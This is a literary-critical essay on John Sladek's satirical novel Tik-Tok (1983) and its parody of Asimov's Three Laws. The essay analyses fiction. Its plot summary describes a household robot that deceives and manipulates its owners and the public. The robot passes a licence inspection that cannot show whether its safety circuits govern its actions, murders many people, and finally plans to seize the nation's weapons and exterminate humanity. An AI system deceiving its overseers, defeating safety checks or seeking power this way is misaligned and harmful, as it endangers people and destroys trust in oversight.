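# John Sladek's Tik-Tok (1983): a robot whose built-in safety rules do not hold

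## Asimov's Three Laws and Sladek's earlier parodies, up to 1983

*Tik-Tok* is a short satirical novel by the American writer John Sladek, published by Gollancz in London in 1983. Its narrator, Tik-Tok, is a household robot with "asimov circuits", hardware that should make it impossible for him to hurt anyone. He lies and murders anyway, and becomes vice president of the United States.

The circuits are named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics had shaped robot stories for four decades by 1983. Sladek had been making fun of those laws since 1972, and the novel is his harshest attack on them.

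### The Three Laws

Asimov first set the laws out in full in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

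The ranking of the laws matters as much as their content. A robot will refuse an order to kill, because human safety outranks obedience, but it will apparently have to obey an order to take itself apart, because obedience outranks survival. Asimov credited the formulation to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation in December 1940. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in the stories Asimov had been bringing him.

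Asimov wanted to write a different kind of robot story. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes his recollection of the stock plot of the 1920s, in which someone built a robot and the robot destroyed its maker. That plot drew on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and on *R.U.R.*, the Czech play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot". Asimov was tired of it. "My robots were machines designed by engineers," he wrote, "not pseudo-men created by blasphemers." In 1964, according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, he argued that people build safeguards into everything from stairs to knives to steam engines, and would build them into robots too.

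Asimov probably exaggerated how common the old plot still was. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots*, magazine stories from around 1940 show little fear of the machine. A robot takes over the world in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), but by the end of the decade fictional robots were more often noble or misunderstood, and in one story a man marries one. Harmless robots therefore predated Asimov, who added a reason why they *had* to be harmless. Other writers adopted that reason so widely that many never spelled it out.

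Asimov's robots, unlike people, cannot break the laws that govern them, because engineers build a representation of those laws into the circuitry of the "positronic brain". As Clarke explains, it should never even occur to a robot to try.

The laws often cause trouble in Asimov's stories. The robot in "Runaround" is an expensive model whose strengthened Third Law conflicts with its other priorities. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. "Little Lost Robot" (1947) concerns robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. In "– That Thou Art Mindful of Him!" (1974), two robots work out which humans are fit to give them orders, and each concludes that the other is the fittest "human" in the room. Asimov welcomed these problems, writing that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the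 conflicts and ..." he needed for new plots.

In these stories the trouble comes from what a law means or from an engineer who has tampered with the wording, never from a robot that simply disregards the laws. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) departs from this pattern a little, since its vast stationary computers do small harms to individuals for the good of humanity, but they do so out of a kind of excess loyalty to the First Law. Sladek gives his murderous robot a political career, and Asimov had already written about a candidate who may or may not be a machine in "Evidence" (1946). Nobody can settle the question by watching the candidate, because the laws would make a robot behave just as a very good man would.

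The magazines of the 1950s had plenty of murderous robots, and Sladek was not the first to distrust built-in benevolence. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm take the order so literally that they resort to lobotomy. Williamson's robots follow their rule too well, whereas in *Tik-Tok* everyone believes in a rule that does not hold. The novel thus removes the assumption on which Asimov's puzzles depend, that robots are bound by their built-in laws.

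### Baum's clockwork man

The robot's name is older than Asimov's laws. The first Tik-Tok is the round copper clockwork man of L. Frank Baum's Oz books, who has major parts in *Ozma of Oz* (1907) and *Tik-Tok of Oz* (1914). He has separate mechanisms for thought, speech and movement, and someone else has to wind them all because his elbows do not bend far enough. His label reads that he "Thinks, Speaks, Acts and Does Everything But Live".

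Five years before Sladek's novel, Abrahm and Kenter (1978) argued in *Tik-Tok and the Three Laws of Robotics*, published in *Science Fiction Studies*, that Baum's Tik-Tok embodied the laws more than twenty-five years before Asimov thought of them. They began by comparing Baum's Dorothy and Tik-Tok with the small girl and her mechanical nursemaid in "Robbie", Asimov's earliest robot story, which he said gave him his first "dim notion" of the laws. In that story, the girl's father explains that the robot has no choice about being loyal and gentle, since he is "a machine — made so."

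They then go through the laws one at a time. For the First Law, they point out that Tik-Tok never injures or threatens a human being, and shows no malice even when a friend's slap on the back knocks him over. He also defends Dorothy when she is in danger. When the Wheelers, creatures with wheels for hands and feet, attack her, he beats them off with her dinner pail, and he later knocks down palace guards who have come to arrest her, until his spring runs down. For the Second Law, they cite his own statements that he is Dorothy's slave and will do whatever she commands. For the Third Law, they cite his dealings with the nomes, the underground people whose king would like to melt him. Tik-Tok warns the nomes that he will fight if they try to capture him, and aims a rifle.

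In *Tik-Tok of Oz* the powerful Great Jinjin accepts the clockwork man Tik-Tok's word without question, because "his machinery will not allow him to lie". Abrahm and Kenter take this as proof of a perfectly logical mind. It is also a tighter constraint than any in Asimov, whose laws do not mention honesty and in "Liar!" require deceit. Sladek gave Tik-Tok's name to a robot who lies for a living and is the reader's only source for his own story.

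Baum's Tik-Tok is quite violent, so the argument for Baum's priority works only because Abrahm and Kenter class everyone he fights as nonhuman and therefore outside the laws. They also class Queen Ann of Oogaboo, who tries to recruit him for her army, as nonhuman, reasoning that he could never have questioned her about the salary if she had been a human woman. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. His promise to obey Dorothy is also conditional on her keeping him wound up. The two critics acknowledge this, and suggest that a machine that needs people to wind it has its own motive for not hurting them. On that reading, Baum wrote about a bargain between a servant and his mistress at least as much as about a law inside a machine.

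They are more convincing about the old plot. Smith and Tinker, the makers of Baum's Tik-Tok, belong to a period when fictional inventors were liable to be killed by their inventions. Baum gets rid of both men without involving the robot. Smith paints a river so lifelike that he falls in and drowns, and Tinker climbs to the moon on a ladder and pulls it up after him.

In a note, Abrahm and Kenter call the laws "human wish given fictive technological form", and they end their essay by wondering what the first real conscious robot will mean when it looks round the laboratory and politely thanks its makers. Whether or not Sladek had seen the essay, his title leads readers who know Oz to expect a faithful copper servant.

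### Sladek before *Tik-Tok*

Sladek (1937–2000) was born in Iowa. In 1966 he moved to Britain, where he stayed for two decades and joined the New Wave, the experimental movement in science fiction that centred on Michael Moorcock's magazine *New Worlds*. In his first science fiction novel, *The Reproductive System* (1968), a self-reproducing device is let loose on a small American town. In *The Müller-Fokker Effect* (1970), a man's personality ends up on computer tape, and several copies get out. The book got little response, and he published no more science fiction novels for ten years. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sladek, John T*, the shifting relation between humans and robots is the main concern of nearly all the longer works he wrote alone.

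Two of Sladek's books from the 1970s bear on *Tik-Tok*. *The New Apocrypha* (1973) is a scathing survey of cults and pseudosciences. *Arachne Rising* (1977), published under the name James Vogh, is a hoax announcing a lost thirteenth sign of the zodiac. Many readers apparently believed it, so Sladek knew from experience how readily people accept a confident technical account of something that does not exist.

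Sladek also parodied other science fiction writers, and his first attack on the Three Laws was one of these parodies. "Broot Force" appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in September 1972, with Asimov's name in the title and most of its letters replaced by asterisks. When Sladek collected the story in *The Steam-Driven Boy* the next year, he credited it to "Iclick as-i-move", which sounds like "Isaac Asimov" when read aloud. Its robots obey the Laws of Robish, which are word for word the same as Asimov's. According to Langford's *It's The Law*, Sladek explained that they are nevertheless the Laws of Robish.

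In Sladek's 1972 parody, robots find loopholes in the Three Laws, and people die. Paine (2010), in *When the Careless Killer Robots Come*, retells one of the jokes loosely from memory: a robot on a test run massacres the customers of a department store, then explains that it thought the word in the First Law was "inure", not "injure". The joke exaggerates Asimov's own method. In one of his stories, a robot wrecks an experiment because it was told to pull a bar "firmly" and does not know how firmly a human would pull. Sladek still left the laws in force in 1972 and mocked only the quibbling over their wording. He later reused the parody's pun on Asimov's name in *Tik-Tok*, which begins with the words "As I move my hand to write this statement". Grayman14 (2015), a reader's review of the novel, points out the allusion.

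Sladek conceived *Roderick* (1980) and its sequel, *Roderick at Random* (1983), as a single novel about a robot who learns about the world as a child does, mostly from bad teachers. In *Roderick and Roderick at Random by John Sladek*, Kratz (2019) recounts that a university team builds Roderick when research into artificial intelligence is illegal, then hides him with a couple who ignore him and leave him to the television. Kidnappers later take him from a kinder foster home and sell him, and his new owner makes him tell fortunes in a carnival. Hardly anyone believes that he is a robot, and at school he passes for a disturbed boy.

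A priest at Roderick's Catholic school, who likes philosophical science fiction, gives him Asimov to read in the hope of curing the child of his delusion. Roderick keeps wondering when the character called "I" will appear in *I, Robot*, a running joke that Groce, a computer scientist, mentions in an essay on the two books. Roderick then takes the Three Laws apart so thoroughly that the priest suffers a crisis of faith.

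Roderick's argument, as Aradia (2019) summarizes it in *The Complete Roderick*, has two parts. In one, he asks why a robot should serve human beings at all, and what reason they have ever given it to do so. Asimov never had to answer this, because his robots' brains make them obey, with or without a reason. Roderick has no such built-in obedience. He has picked up his ideas from the people around him, who have neglected and sold him, so the question is fair coming from him, even though he asks it without resentment.

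The laws also contradict themselves. Their ranking settles conflicts between laws, but it cannot settle a conflict within the First Law, which forbids both doing harm and allowing it. In Clarke's example, a man orders a robot to hurt someone and threatens to kill himself if it refuses. If the robot obeys, it injures a human being, but if it refuses, it may be letting the man die.

Asimov's solution is to let the robot weigh the harms. Robbie knocks the breath out of the little girl in his care to save her from a tractor. That is sensible, but it turns a flat prohibition into a matter of judgment, and a robot's judgment can be wrong. Asimov knew about this logical problem and had been writing stories about it since the 1940s. The question about motive is more damaging, because it shows how much the laws depend on the wiring and that they give a robot no reason to be good if the wiring fails.

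Roderick lacks a built-in safeguard but is good anyway. Glenn (2024), in *SEMIOPUNK (20)*, compares him to Voltaire's Candide and notes that he innocently skewers the Three Laws, while Groce calls him a "Holy Fool". He wants to please people, and they bully and exploit him for it. *Tik-Tok* came out in the same year as the second Roderick book, which has a bar called the Tik Tok Club. The new robot is supposed to have the safeguard that Roderick lacks, but he is a murderer. Langford writes on his website Ansible, "Naturally Tik-Tok does much better for himself than Roderick."

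## The story of the novel

*Tik-Tok* is a confession that its robot narrator writes in a cell with peeling yellow paint. He expects a trial and then execution by dismantling. He says that he feels no remorse and only wants to put his life in order before it ends, because domestic robots care a great deal about tidiness.

The first words of the book's 26 chapters begin with the letters A to Z in order, starting with "As I move". César Terrón keeps the sequence in his Spanish translation, though he cheats slightly at D. Within chapters, Sladek switches without warning between two stories. One starts around the time of Tik-Tok's first murder and follows his rise, while the other starts earlier, at the factory, and follows him from owner to owner. In chapter 10, kidnappers drag Tik-Tok to a log cabin, where their boss, Smiling Jack, turns out to be an old friend. The earlier story introduces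 Jack only after this, as one of a gang that once hijacked a spaceship.

Tik-Tok does not reveal his first murder, of a blind child named Geraldine Singer, until the end of the opening chapter. By then he has cleaned the sink, painted a wall and poured a policeman a beer.

### The owners

Robots in Detroit built Tik-Tok and a million others like him. The blog review *Tik-Tok by John Sladek* (Antick Musings, 2023) calls his life after that "garishly picaresque", and his owners get increasingly strange.

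Tik-Tok's first owners are the Culpeppers of Tenoaks, a Mississippi plantation restored to its pre-Civil War splendour, with robots as slaves. An ancestor paid for it by selling the government the *Leviathan*, a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier the size of Delaware that was meant to travel over land. The ship cost every American more than twenty thousand dollars, was unreliable on land and not much better at sea, and was eventually scrapped.

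At Tenoaks, Tik-Tok falls in love with Gumdrop, a lady's maid. Orlando, the elder son, secretly films the two robots having sex, shows the film to his drunken friends and stages a mock wedding. He wants to weld the robots together, but the old robot butler stops him, and the guests make the couple jump over a vacuum cleaner instead. The robots take their marriage seriously. It ends when the family goes bankrupt. Orlando's brother Clayton is building a full-size copy of the Great Pyramid and decides its tip should be solid gold. He needs more than 430 million ounces, and his own buying drives up the price. After the bankruptcy, an auctioneer sells Tik-Tok while Gumdrop is away in Spain.

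Tik-Tok's next owner, Colonel Jitney, runs cheap pancake restaurants. The meat in the pancakes, which Jitney passes off as duck, comes from the aborted young of a rare armadillo-like animal at the zoo, though SuperSummary's plot summary describes it as a rare bird. Jitney also keeps live ducks for sex, and when he suspects Tik-Tok of interfering with them, he has the robot's sexual parts removed. He later shoots himself, leaving debts of two million dollars.

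Judge Juggernaut buys robots in batches and smashes them with a car jack because he cannot legally kill his human enemies. Tik-Tok watches him destroy four, then goads him into a chase round the garden, hoping the old man's heart will give out. This early attempt to manipulate a human fails because the judge is a strong runner.

The Reverend Flint Orifice, a travelling evangelist, finds what is left of Tik-Tok in an alley and has him repaired. Tik-Tok's job is to sit in the congregation, weep on cue and confess to a ruined life pieced together from country songs. A button in his navel scrambles his speech, so he seems to speak in tongues. One day lint jams the button, and the audience hears him plainly, mocking their intelligence. Flint has a plan for such emergencies, a fake assassination with blanks, but the secretary he picks to fire the gun is in love with him and uses real bullets.

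Flint's organisation then sends Tik-Tok to Mars with a missionary, Deacon Cooper. The voyage is supposed to take about 850 days, and the two pass the time learning Martian slang from videos. When Jack's gang hijacks the ship, the deacon walks up to them speaking the slang, and one of them shoots him. Tik-Tok survives by making himself useful, and is soon planning the hijackers' parties. The captain then laughs as he tells the hijackers that the ship is falling into the sun, and they kill him too.

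One of the hijackers, Maggie Dial, used to investigate insurance claims. She works out from some old notepaper, the shortage of food and the captain's spurs that the ship has never left Earth. It is part of an insurance fraud and will soon blow up, and the captain had meant to ride away on a horse that was disguised as a cow. She opens the hatch onto a desert. Tik-Tok says he learned the trick there and that his own company has since destroyed many ships the same way.

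After that he sweeps floors for Dr Hekyll, a country doctor who stays at his club while a robot named Buttons treats the patients. Hekyll and Buttons treat a preacher with gangrene whose sect rejects medicine. They replace his body bit by bit with parts of Buttons's until only his head is human, and the head explodes during his next sermon. With the practice ruined, Tik-Tok ends up at Sam's Soul City, a second-hand lot where the robots stand in rows and may not move or speak. He tells a salesman that he is going mad, and the man laughs.

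The Studebakers, a suburban couple, find him there, according to SuperSummary, which mistakenly calls the husband Claud instead of Duane. Their children read the Oz books and name the robot Tik-Tok. He had other names earlier, and the hijackers called him Banjo.

### From the mural to the studio

Tik-Tok's rise begins while the Studebakers are on holiday, when he throws Geraldine's blood on their dining-room wall and turns the stain into a mural, "Three Blind Mice". He knows they will hate it, so he invites the local newspaper to see it before they get home. Duane and Barbie are appalled and talk of exchanging him. He tells Barbie that he painted it for the children, and by then the paper has run an article, so they let him stay.

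He sends the cutting to Hornby Weatherfield, a well-known art critic, who praises the mural in a national magazine as the work of a simple machine mind with no human program behind it. In return for his help, Weatherfield wants two paintings immediately and two more every year. The income from the other paintings goes to the Studebakers, because a robot cannot own anything.

Tik-Tok also needs someone to blame for the murder. He picks Mr Tucker, an elderly man whom the other neighbours already find odd. Tucker has a green beard and chalks equations on the pavement, both symptoms of a tropical disease caught in a forgotten war. On the night of the killing, Tik-Tok visits him with a bag of what he says are giblets for soup, and spills it over the sick man's bed. He leaves the girl's dark glasses under Tucker's elbow and wonders aloud whether a fever could make a man do terrible things without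 knowing it. The police take a week to come and then ask the wrong questions, so Tik-Tok has to prompt them with an anonymous call.

He still lives in the Studebakers' house, and he wants a studio of his own. He gets it by means of two deceptions.

The children, Jupiter and Henrietta, are bored and hang around the garage where Tik-Tok paints. Jupiter is scraping at things with a sharp stone, and Henrietta has stepped on a tube of ochre. Tik-Tok takes the boy's hand, with the stone still in it, and drags it across one of his best canvases. Then he wipes the girl's shoe on another. That evening he shows both pictures to the parents. He tells them that he would hate to get the children into trouble but also hates to see the family lose money, and he puts the damage at about sixty thousand dollars. Duane promises that it will not happen again. Tik-Tok replies that he does not blame the children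 and that it might be kinder to put temptation out of their reach, perhaps by moving his work somewhere else.

The parents accuse the children without Tik-Tok having to, so he can defend the children, and what he wants now looks like concern for the family. The trick works on Barbie, who points out that his earnings would pay for another robot to do the housework. Duane wants the money but also wants to keep giving orders, so the trick fails on him.

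Duane starts inventing chores, and one day he tells Tik-Tok to clear the gutters. Tik-Tok offers to send the new robot, but Duane insists that Tik-Tok do it himself. From the top of the ladder, Tik-Tok sees that the gutters are clean. He makes sure nobody is watching and throws himself off.

For several days a team from the manufacturer works on Tik-Tok while he tells everyone that he may never paint again. Weatherfield and Barbie are furious with Duane, who is also angry with himself. Once Duane is worn down, Tik-Tok suddenly recovers and moves into a studio in the city, where he can come and go as he likes. The fall succeeds because so many people have a financial interest in Tik-Tok's hands. It also looks like an accident, since the Third Law is supposed to make a robot protect itself.

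### Robbery, business and politics

In the city Tik-Tok soon trains other robots to do most of his painting, then adds a few finishing touches and signs their pictures. Thirty reconditioned machines are eventually turning out nearly a picture a week. He finds other recruits on the riverbank where owners abandon broken robots. One is a blind bomb-disposal robot, which gives him a bomb in return for new eyes and legs. Tik-Tok puts the bomb on an airliner, and he is at one of Weatherfield's parties when news that 807 people may be dead appears on the wall. He later sends the bereaved abusive letters.

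Tik-Tok's robots do not believe that he is acting for himself. The bomb-maker assumes that a human master is giving the orders, so Tik-Tok tells him that the gang's first raid, on a jewellery shop, is for a very realistic film. The robots go in with live weapons and leave no witnesses. In a later job, planned by Smiling Jack, they pipe acid into a bank vault and pump out the dissolved gold. When a badly planned raid on another bank goes wrong, Jack uses a tank to rescue Tik-Tok, who thanks him and shoots him through the eye.

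A robot cannot own a business, so a lawyer puts Tik-Tok's company, the Clockman Corporation, under the ownership of a pension fund and makes Tik-Tok the only employee with a right to a pension. The board must therefore run everything in his interest. The legal precedents come from California, where the courts have had to decide who keeps the robot after a divorce and the legislature has declared satellites "sentient" to get around a lawsuit by believers in a flat Earth.

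Clockman's most profitable idea is a private hospital that admits only the insured. Emergency patients have to sign a policy at the door and pay a year's premiums for each day they stay. The hospital keeps them until their money runs out, then evicts them. Tik-Tok takes a group of advertising men to watch the evictions from his limousine, with champagne. Orderlies put patients out on the pavement in pyjamas, one of them halfway through an appendix operation, along with newborn babies in cardboard cots. He tells his guests that this is the future. One suggests presenting the hospital as exclusive, like a golf club.

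Meanwhile, Tik-Tok becomes the public face of robot rights, adapting his manner to his audience. When students campaigning for robot wages ask him to lead them, he swears at them and insults them for being made of meat, which thrills them. On television he is humble and asks only that people say hello to the little spark of humanity inside every robot.

Tik-Tok has opponents by now, chiefly an anti-robot movement that Duane Studebaker has founded. He discredits it by poisoning the pickles at a hamburger stand in a poor district and framing the manager. Beforehand, he hires a prostitute to talk the manager into having the movement's symbol, a can opener, tattooed on his chest, and he hides poison in the manager's car. Then he calls the police and tells them a robot did it. Mobs destroy hundreds of robots that night. The next day the police arrest the manager, and the public is relieved to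 think the poisoner was human.

Tik-Tok's greatest success is a fire at one of Clockman's retirement homes, which he has burned down because it is losing money. He has the fire set on a Saturday night, when the home is fullest, with sacks of cement blocking the emergency exits and a film crew he has hired waiting nearby. He climbs the scaffolding, which he has rigged to collapse behind him, looks over the trapped residents and chooses one old woman to carry down a burning rope. The heat melts his face, and he keeps it that way for a week for the cameras.

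The rescue makes him a national hero while the states are voting on the Thirty-first Amendment, which passes and makes robots citizens. General Cord, whose portrait he once painted, calls to offer him a place on a presidential ticket with Governor Maxwell. The party's strategists estimate that there are about five hundred million robot voters, since robots have no minimum voting age. The strategists do not want him to run for president, partly because they doubt that robots would vote for a robot this year.

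### The ending

A game of chess leads to his downfall. For years Tik-Tok has played chess against a shabby old man in Nixon Park and lost nine games in ten. He keeps a record of the results, and a company statistician who picks it up by mistake finds that Tik-Tok wins when there are many sunspots. Because sunspots interfere with radio, Tik-Tok realises that the old man has been getting his moves from a computer through a hidden transmitter. He strangles the old man on the grass, then looks round at people who all seem to be enjoying the summer afternoon.

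But somebody has a photograph (a video, according to SuperSummary). It comes out during the campaign, and the police arrest Tik-Tok. In his cell he writes the confession, which is published as *I, Robot*, the title of Asimov's collection, and its readers turn him into a folk hero.

Tik-Tok's lawyer advises him to plead no contest, which means accepting the charges without admitting guilt, and expects him to go free. Although Tik-Tok has spent the campaign asking the country to treat robots as people, part of his defence is that he was not legally a person when he committed many of the crimes. Until the amendment passed he was property, and property cannot be tried for murder. This covers even the killing in the photograph, because the states were still voting on the amendment when he strangled the old man.

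Maxwell still wants Tik-Tok and promises him the vice-presidency, but in the book Tik-Tok has neither his freedom nor the office. R. (2007), a reader on Goodreads, quotes a line from the novel that matches this: "you almost made me Vice President, how about that?" Summaries of the novel often go further than the book. In some he is elected, and in SuperSummary's the public releases him from prison and revives his candidacy.

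The last chapter ends on the night before the trial. Tik-Tok began his confession expecting to be dismantled, but he now expects to go free. Once he is in office, he plans to kill Maxwell, take control of the country's weapons and exterminate the human race.

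## Why the asimov circuits fail, and what the satire attacks

Tik-Tok gives a short history of the asimov circuits in the first chapter of the novel. Domestic robots came in shortly before the year 2000, and at first their makers faced problems that looked insoluble. People wanted a machine that could do nearly everything a person does without being like a person. A simple robot needed detailed instructions for every task, and few people would trust it with the porcelain. A clever one might stand at the sink wondering what porcelain is, or prefer to do nothing all day.

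The circuits made clever robots saleable. They did little to stop a robot getting lost in thought over a plate, but they dealt with the buyer's fear of having something like a person in the house. But the guarantee has gaps, even in Tik-Tok's brief description. The circuits only roughly follow the Three Laws. A robot cannot kill or injure anyone unless somebody, such as the army, has programmed it to, and according to rumour army robots carry extra circuits that cancel the asimovs. As far as Tik-Tok knows, domestic robots have no such override, and the authorities test and license them as harmless. He adds, however, that the tests became less certain as robots grew more intelligent and complex, which means a licence proves less about the intelligent robots that people pay for.

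### The inspection

Tik-Tok kills Geraldine Singer and puts most of her body through the waste disposal unit in the Studebakers' kitchen sink. Officer Wiggins comes looking for her later that day, while the unit is in pieces for cleaning. He mistakes a plastic bag in the fridge for giblets and pushes it aside to reach a second beer.

Wiggins asks for the robot's licence mostly out of spite, because the luxury of the house annoys him. Tik-Tok bows his head to show two slots in the back of his neck, and Wiggins plugs in a radio. It checks the robot's identity, ownership, service record, logic and language processors, asimov circuits and motor functions against data in distant computers, and everything matches. Wiggins jokes that at least he now knows Tik-Tok did not put the girl down the waste disposal.

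A check like this can show that the robot is the machine on file and that nobody has swapped or altered the parts the radio reads. It would catch a stolen robot, or an owner who had removed the circuits. It cannot show that the machine was safe when it was made, because a factory fault would match the record. It also cannot show that the circuits still control what the robot does. Wiggins takes the report on Tik-Tok's parts as evidence of what Tik-Tok did that afternoon, so he stops thinking about the bag and the dismantled sink.

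This faith in the circuits protects Tik-Tok more than his cunning does. When he buys a dagger and tells the shop assistant he is going to kill someone with it, the man asks whether he is paying by cash or card. Tik-Tok stabs a stranger outside his studio and goes upstairs to wash his hands. Later he kicks a student's wheelchair down a flight of stairs in front of a security guard, and the crowd turns on the guard for arresting a robot. Grayman14 quotes a line from the novel about this attitude: "Who would want to hear that his toaster was plotting to kill him?" Tik-Tok works out the reason on his walks through the city. People assume any robot in the street is on an errand for its owner, so they rely on the circuits and hardly supervise robots.

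Keith, the student in the wheelchair, comes closer to the truth than the police do. At a philosophy seminar he asks Tik-Tok whether a robot with asimov circuits feels that it has free will. Tik-Tok replies that a human conscience works like an alarm, going off when someone thinks of doing wrong, whereas he never thinks of hurting anyone. Keith cannot see how this would work in a mind designed much like a human one. He asks whether Tik-Tok gets angry, and Tik-Tok says he does. When Keith asks whether he gets angry enough to punch somebody, Tik-Tok says the idea never crosses his mind and that he supposes he is a pacifist. Tik-Tok is giving Asimov's own account of how the laws work, but he is a murderer, and he kills Keith after the class.

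Another student, Nancy, suggests that someone could in theory probe a robot's mental states while it paints and compare them, stage by stage, with the picture. Tik-Tok let Wiggins plug in the radio without fuss, but this proposal makes him anxious. He jokes that he hopes nobody will put a screwdriver in his head, and Nancy assures him it is only a thought experiment.

### Four explanations

At the end of the first chapter, Tik-Tok suggests that he committed the murder either because he has a rare malfunction or because he has outgrown some crude limits. He decides to find out which by keeping notes, and labels the killing Experiment A.

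Most descriptions of the book say that the asimov circuits malfunctioned. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes them as "gone on the blink", and the blurb from the publisher, Orion Books, says that something "had gone terribly wrong" with them. This is the simplest explanation, and it explains why other robots behave well. But the radio should have detected a burned-out part. It could have missed a manufacturing flaw, and in chapter 2 Tik-Tok says the fatal defect probably dates from when his makers vulcanised his brain in a furnace.

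He takes this back almost immediately. He argues that human beings have moral rules and constantly break them, but a robot has only the rules its makers built in. If a law is not in his circuits, it is not his law, and he cannot have broken it. The argument is self-serving but quite good. The owners call the robot defective because he does not do what they paid for, but he sees no defect, only what the machine does.

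The idea that he has outgrown the circuits fits the timing better. Geraldine is his first victim, but several owners earlier he had hoped that Judge Juggernaut's heart would fail. On the hijacked ship he amused the gang with a plan to end a party by letting out all the air. One of them objected that the asimov circuits would surely prevent it, and Tik-Tok answered that even a robot is allowed to dream. If the circuits worked as he described them to the seminar, he could not have had either thought. He seems to have gained his freedom slowly, as he gained experience.

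The idea that Tik-Tok outgrew his asimov circuits doesn't explain why none of the million similar robots Detroit built outgrows them too. Some of the others are also curious, including one of his hired painters, who keeps asking what all the pictures are for. Tik-Tok also has an obvious reason to like this explanation, since it makes murder a sign of a superior mind.

In chapter 5 Tik-Tok considers whether the asimov circuits exist at all. He reasons that people wanted robots that could not sin, and liked the idea of turning moral decisions into digital data and cancelling the wrong ones. Perhaps the manufacturers made up the circuits to please their customers, and both humans and robots came to believe in them. Tik-Tok only wonders about this in the passage, although Grayman14 writes that he "decides" the circuits are a delusion. He also raises an objection himself, asking why he is the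 only criminal robot if there are no asimovs.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the robots in Tik-Tok's own gang kill too, as long as they can suppose that a human master wants it. Many of them are former army machines, so the rumoured override may explain their violence, but it does not explain the derelicts on the riverbank. One of them says they stay there because a robot needs a permit to enter the city. Tik-Tok has been wandering around the city for weeks, and nobody has asked him for one. The derelicts are following a rule that no person enforces and, it seems, no circuit either, as robots would if they had only learned to believe they were obedient.

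Tik-Tok's work suggests another explanation. In the opening chapter he says only that the sight of Geraldine eating mud may have made him kill her, and he promises to discuss his motives later. She has mud on her clothes, at the corners of her mouth and even on her dark glasses. When he discusses the murder again near the end of the book, his devotion to cleanliness turns into disgust at human dirt.

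Sladek shows Tik-Tok's concern with cleanliness from the beginning. Before the Studebakers come home, Tik-Tok scrubs the floors by hand and polishes the houseplants with milk, leaf by leaf. He interrupts Weatherfield, who is offering to make him rich, to fish a dead leaf out of the swimming pool. Disgust at dirt is a convincing motive for killing this child, but the circuits were supposed to work whatever a robot felt, so the motive does not explain why they failed. It also hardly explains the later crimes, since Tik-Tok never sees most of the 807 people on the airliner.

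In the late account of the murder, Tik-Tok also says that the asimovs oblige him to fetch Geraldine water, moments before he kills her. He would feel no such obligation if his circuits had burned out long ago or he had outgrown them. If they were working until that minute, it is hard to see how he could have tried to run the judge to death. But a robot who had learned to believe in the circuits might well feel obliged, whether or not they existed.

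Or Tik-Tok may be lying. In the first chapter he describes the day of the murder almost hour by hour but leaves out the murder. He watches Mrs Singer call her daughter to lunch, cleans his paintbrush, goes to the kitchen and says there is nothing to do there except finish cleaning the sink. His account of the judge is also inconsistent. He says that in those days he was like any other robot and felt only an uneasy curiosity about death, but a few pages later he tries to cause a death.

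One reader on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing thinks the story is better because Sladek never says why Tik-Tok kills or when the circuits stopped working. Of the possible explanations, the one that explains the most is that the circuits never existed and the robots only believed in them. It covers the riverbank robots and the errand for water. It would also make the successful inspection meaningless, since the radio would be checking for something that was never there. It doesn't explain why only one robot lost the belief, though the disgust may help explain that.

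### Dr Weaverson and the polite lie

After the murder, Tik-Tok borrows a taped lecture from the public library. The speaker, Dr Weaverson, argues that robots are human enough to have nervous breakdowns. He says a complex domestic robot has to tell the diplomatic lies that any good servant tells to keep an employer calm. Owners expect this, but nobody prepares the robot for it or explains the difference between a convenient fib and a huge and terrible lie. Weaverson then shows a burning house that a robot set on fire because its owner needed the insurance money. He asks whether a robot that will commit arson for its master will also steal, commit perjury, injure people or kill.

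Tik-Tok switches the tape off. He thinks poor Weaverson has understood nothing, because Weaverson imagines a robot killing for a human being's benefit, and Tik-Tok did not kill for anyone.

He is right about himself, but the rest of his gang behave exactly as the lecture predicts. Weaverson also explains where Tik-Tok learned his methods. Tik-Tok says a good robot guesses its master's small wishes before they become orders, but not so often that it frightens him. It should seem slightly less intelligent than its master and be much more careful. These are a servant's skills, which the Three Laws do not forbid, and Tik-Tok needs very few others to manage the Studebakers, the police and eventually the voters.

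### Servitude

Georges Louhans, in a French notice reproduced on LibraryThing, gives another explanation for the malfunction, which is that years of mistreatment burned out the circuits. The inspection is evidence against this too, but Louhans is right to connect the crimes with the way people treat robots. Sladek spends far more of the book on this treatment than on circuitry.

Sladek openly models the robots' condition on American slavery. At Tenoaks the house robots look down on the field robots, who sit outside their cabins at night singing imitations of Stephen Foster's minstrel songs. Tik-Tok and Gumdrop meet on the kitchen porch and notice that they both have sexual equipment. She supposes it is for Orlando, and asks whether he has raped Tik-Tok yet. Orlando likes to wreck the robots he uses. Before he films the couple, their bodies begin to swell into grotesque exaggerations of male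 and female, and neither knows why, so he may have arranged even their desire.

The vacuum cleaner at their mock wedding stands in for the broom that enslaved couples in the American South jumped over when they could not legally marry. At the bankruptcy sale, the youngest Culpepper asks the officials to wait until Gumdrop is back from Spain, so that husband and wife can go to the same buyer. One official tells her that two tinheads jumping over a vacuum cleaner does not make a legal marriage. Orlando says how sorry he is to lose the robots and his horses.

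Property law gives the Studebakers the money from Tik-Tok's paintings, and it continues to affect him throughout his career. An abandoned robot belongs to whoever finds it, so the evangelist who has Tik-Tok repaired also owns him. The bomb-disposal robot lost his eyes when a soldier threw him a live grenade for fun, and the army only docked the soldier's pay for the damage. Antick Musings remarks that Sladek "does not shy away from the implications of enslaving sentient beings as property".

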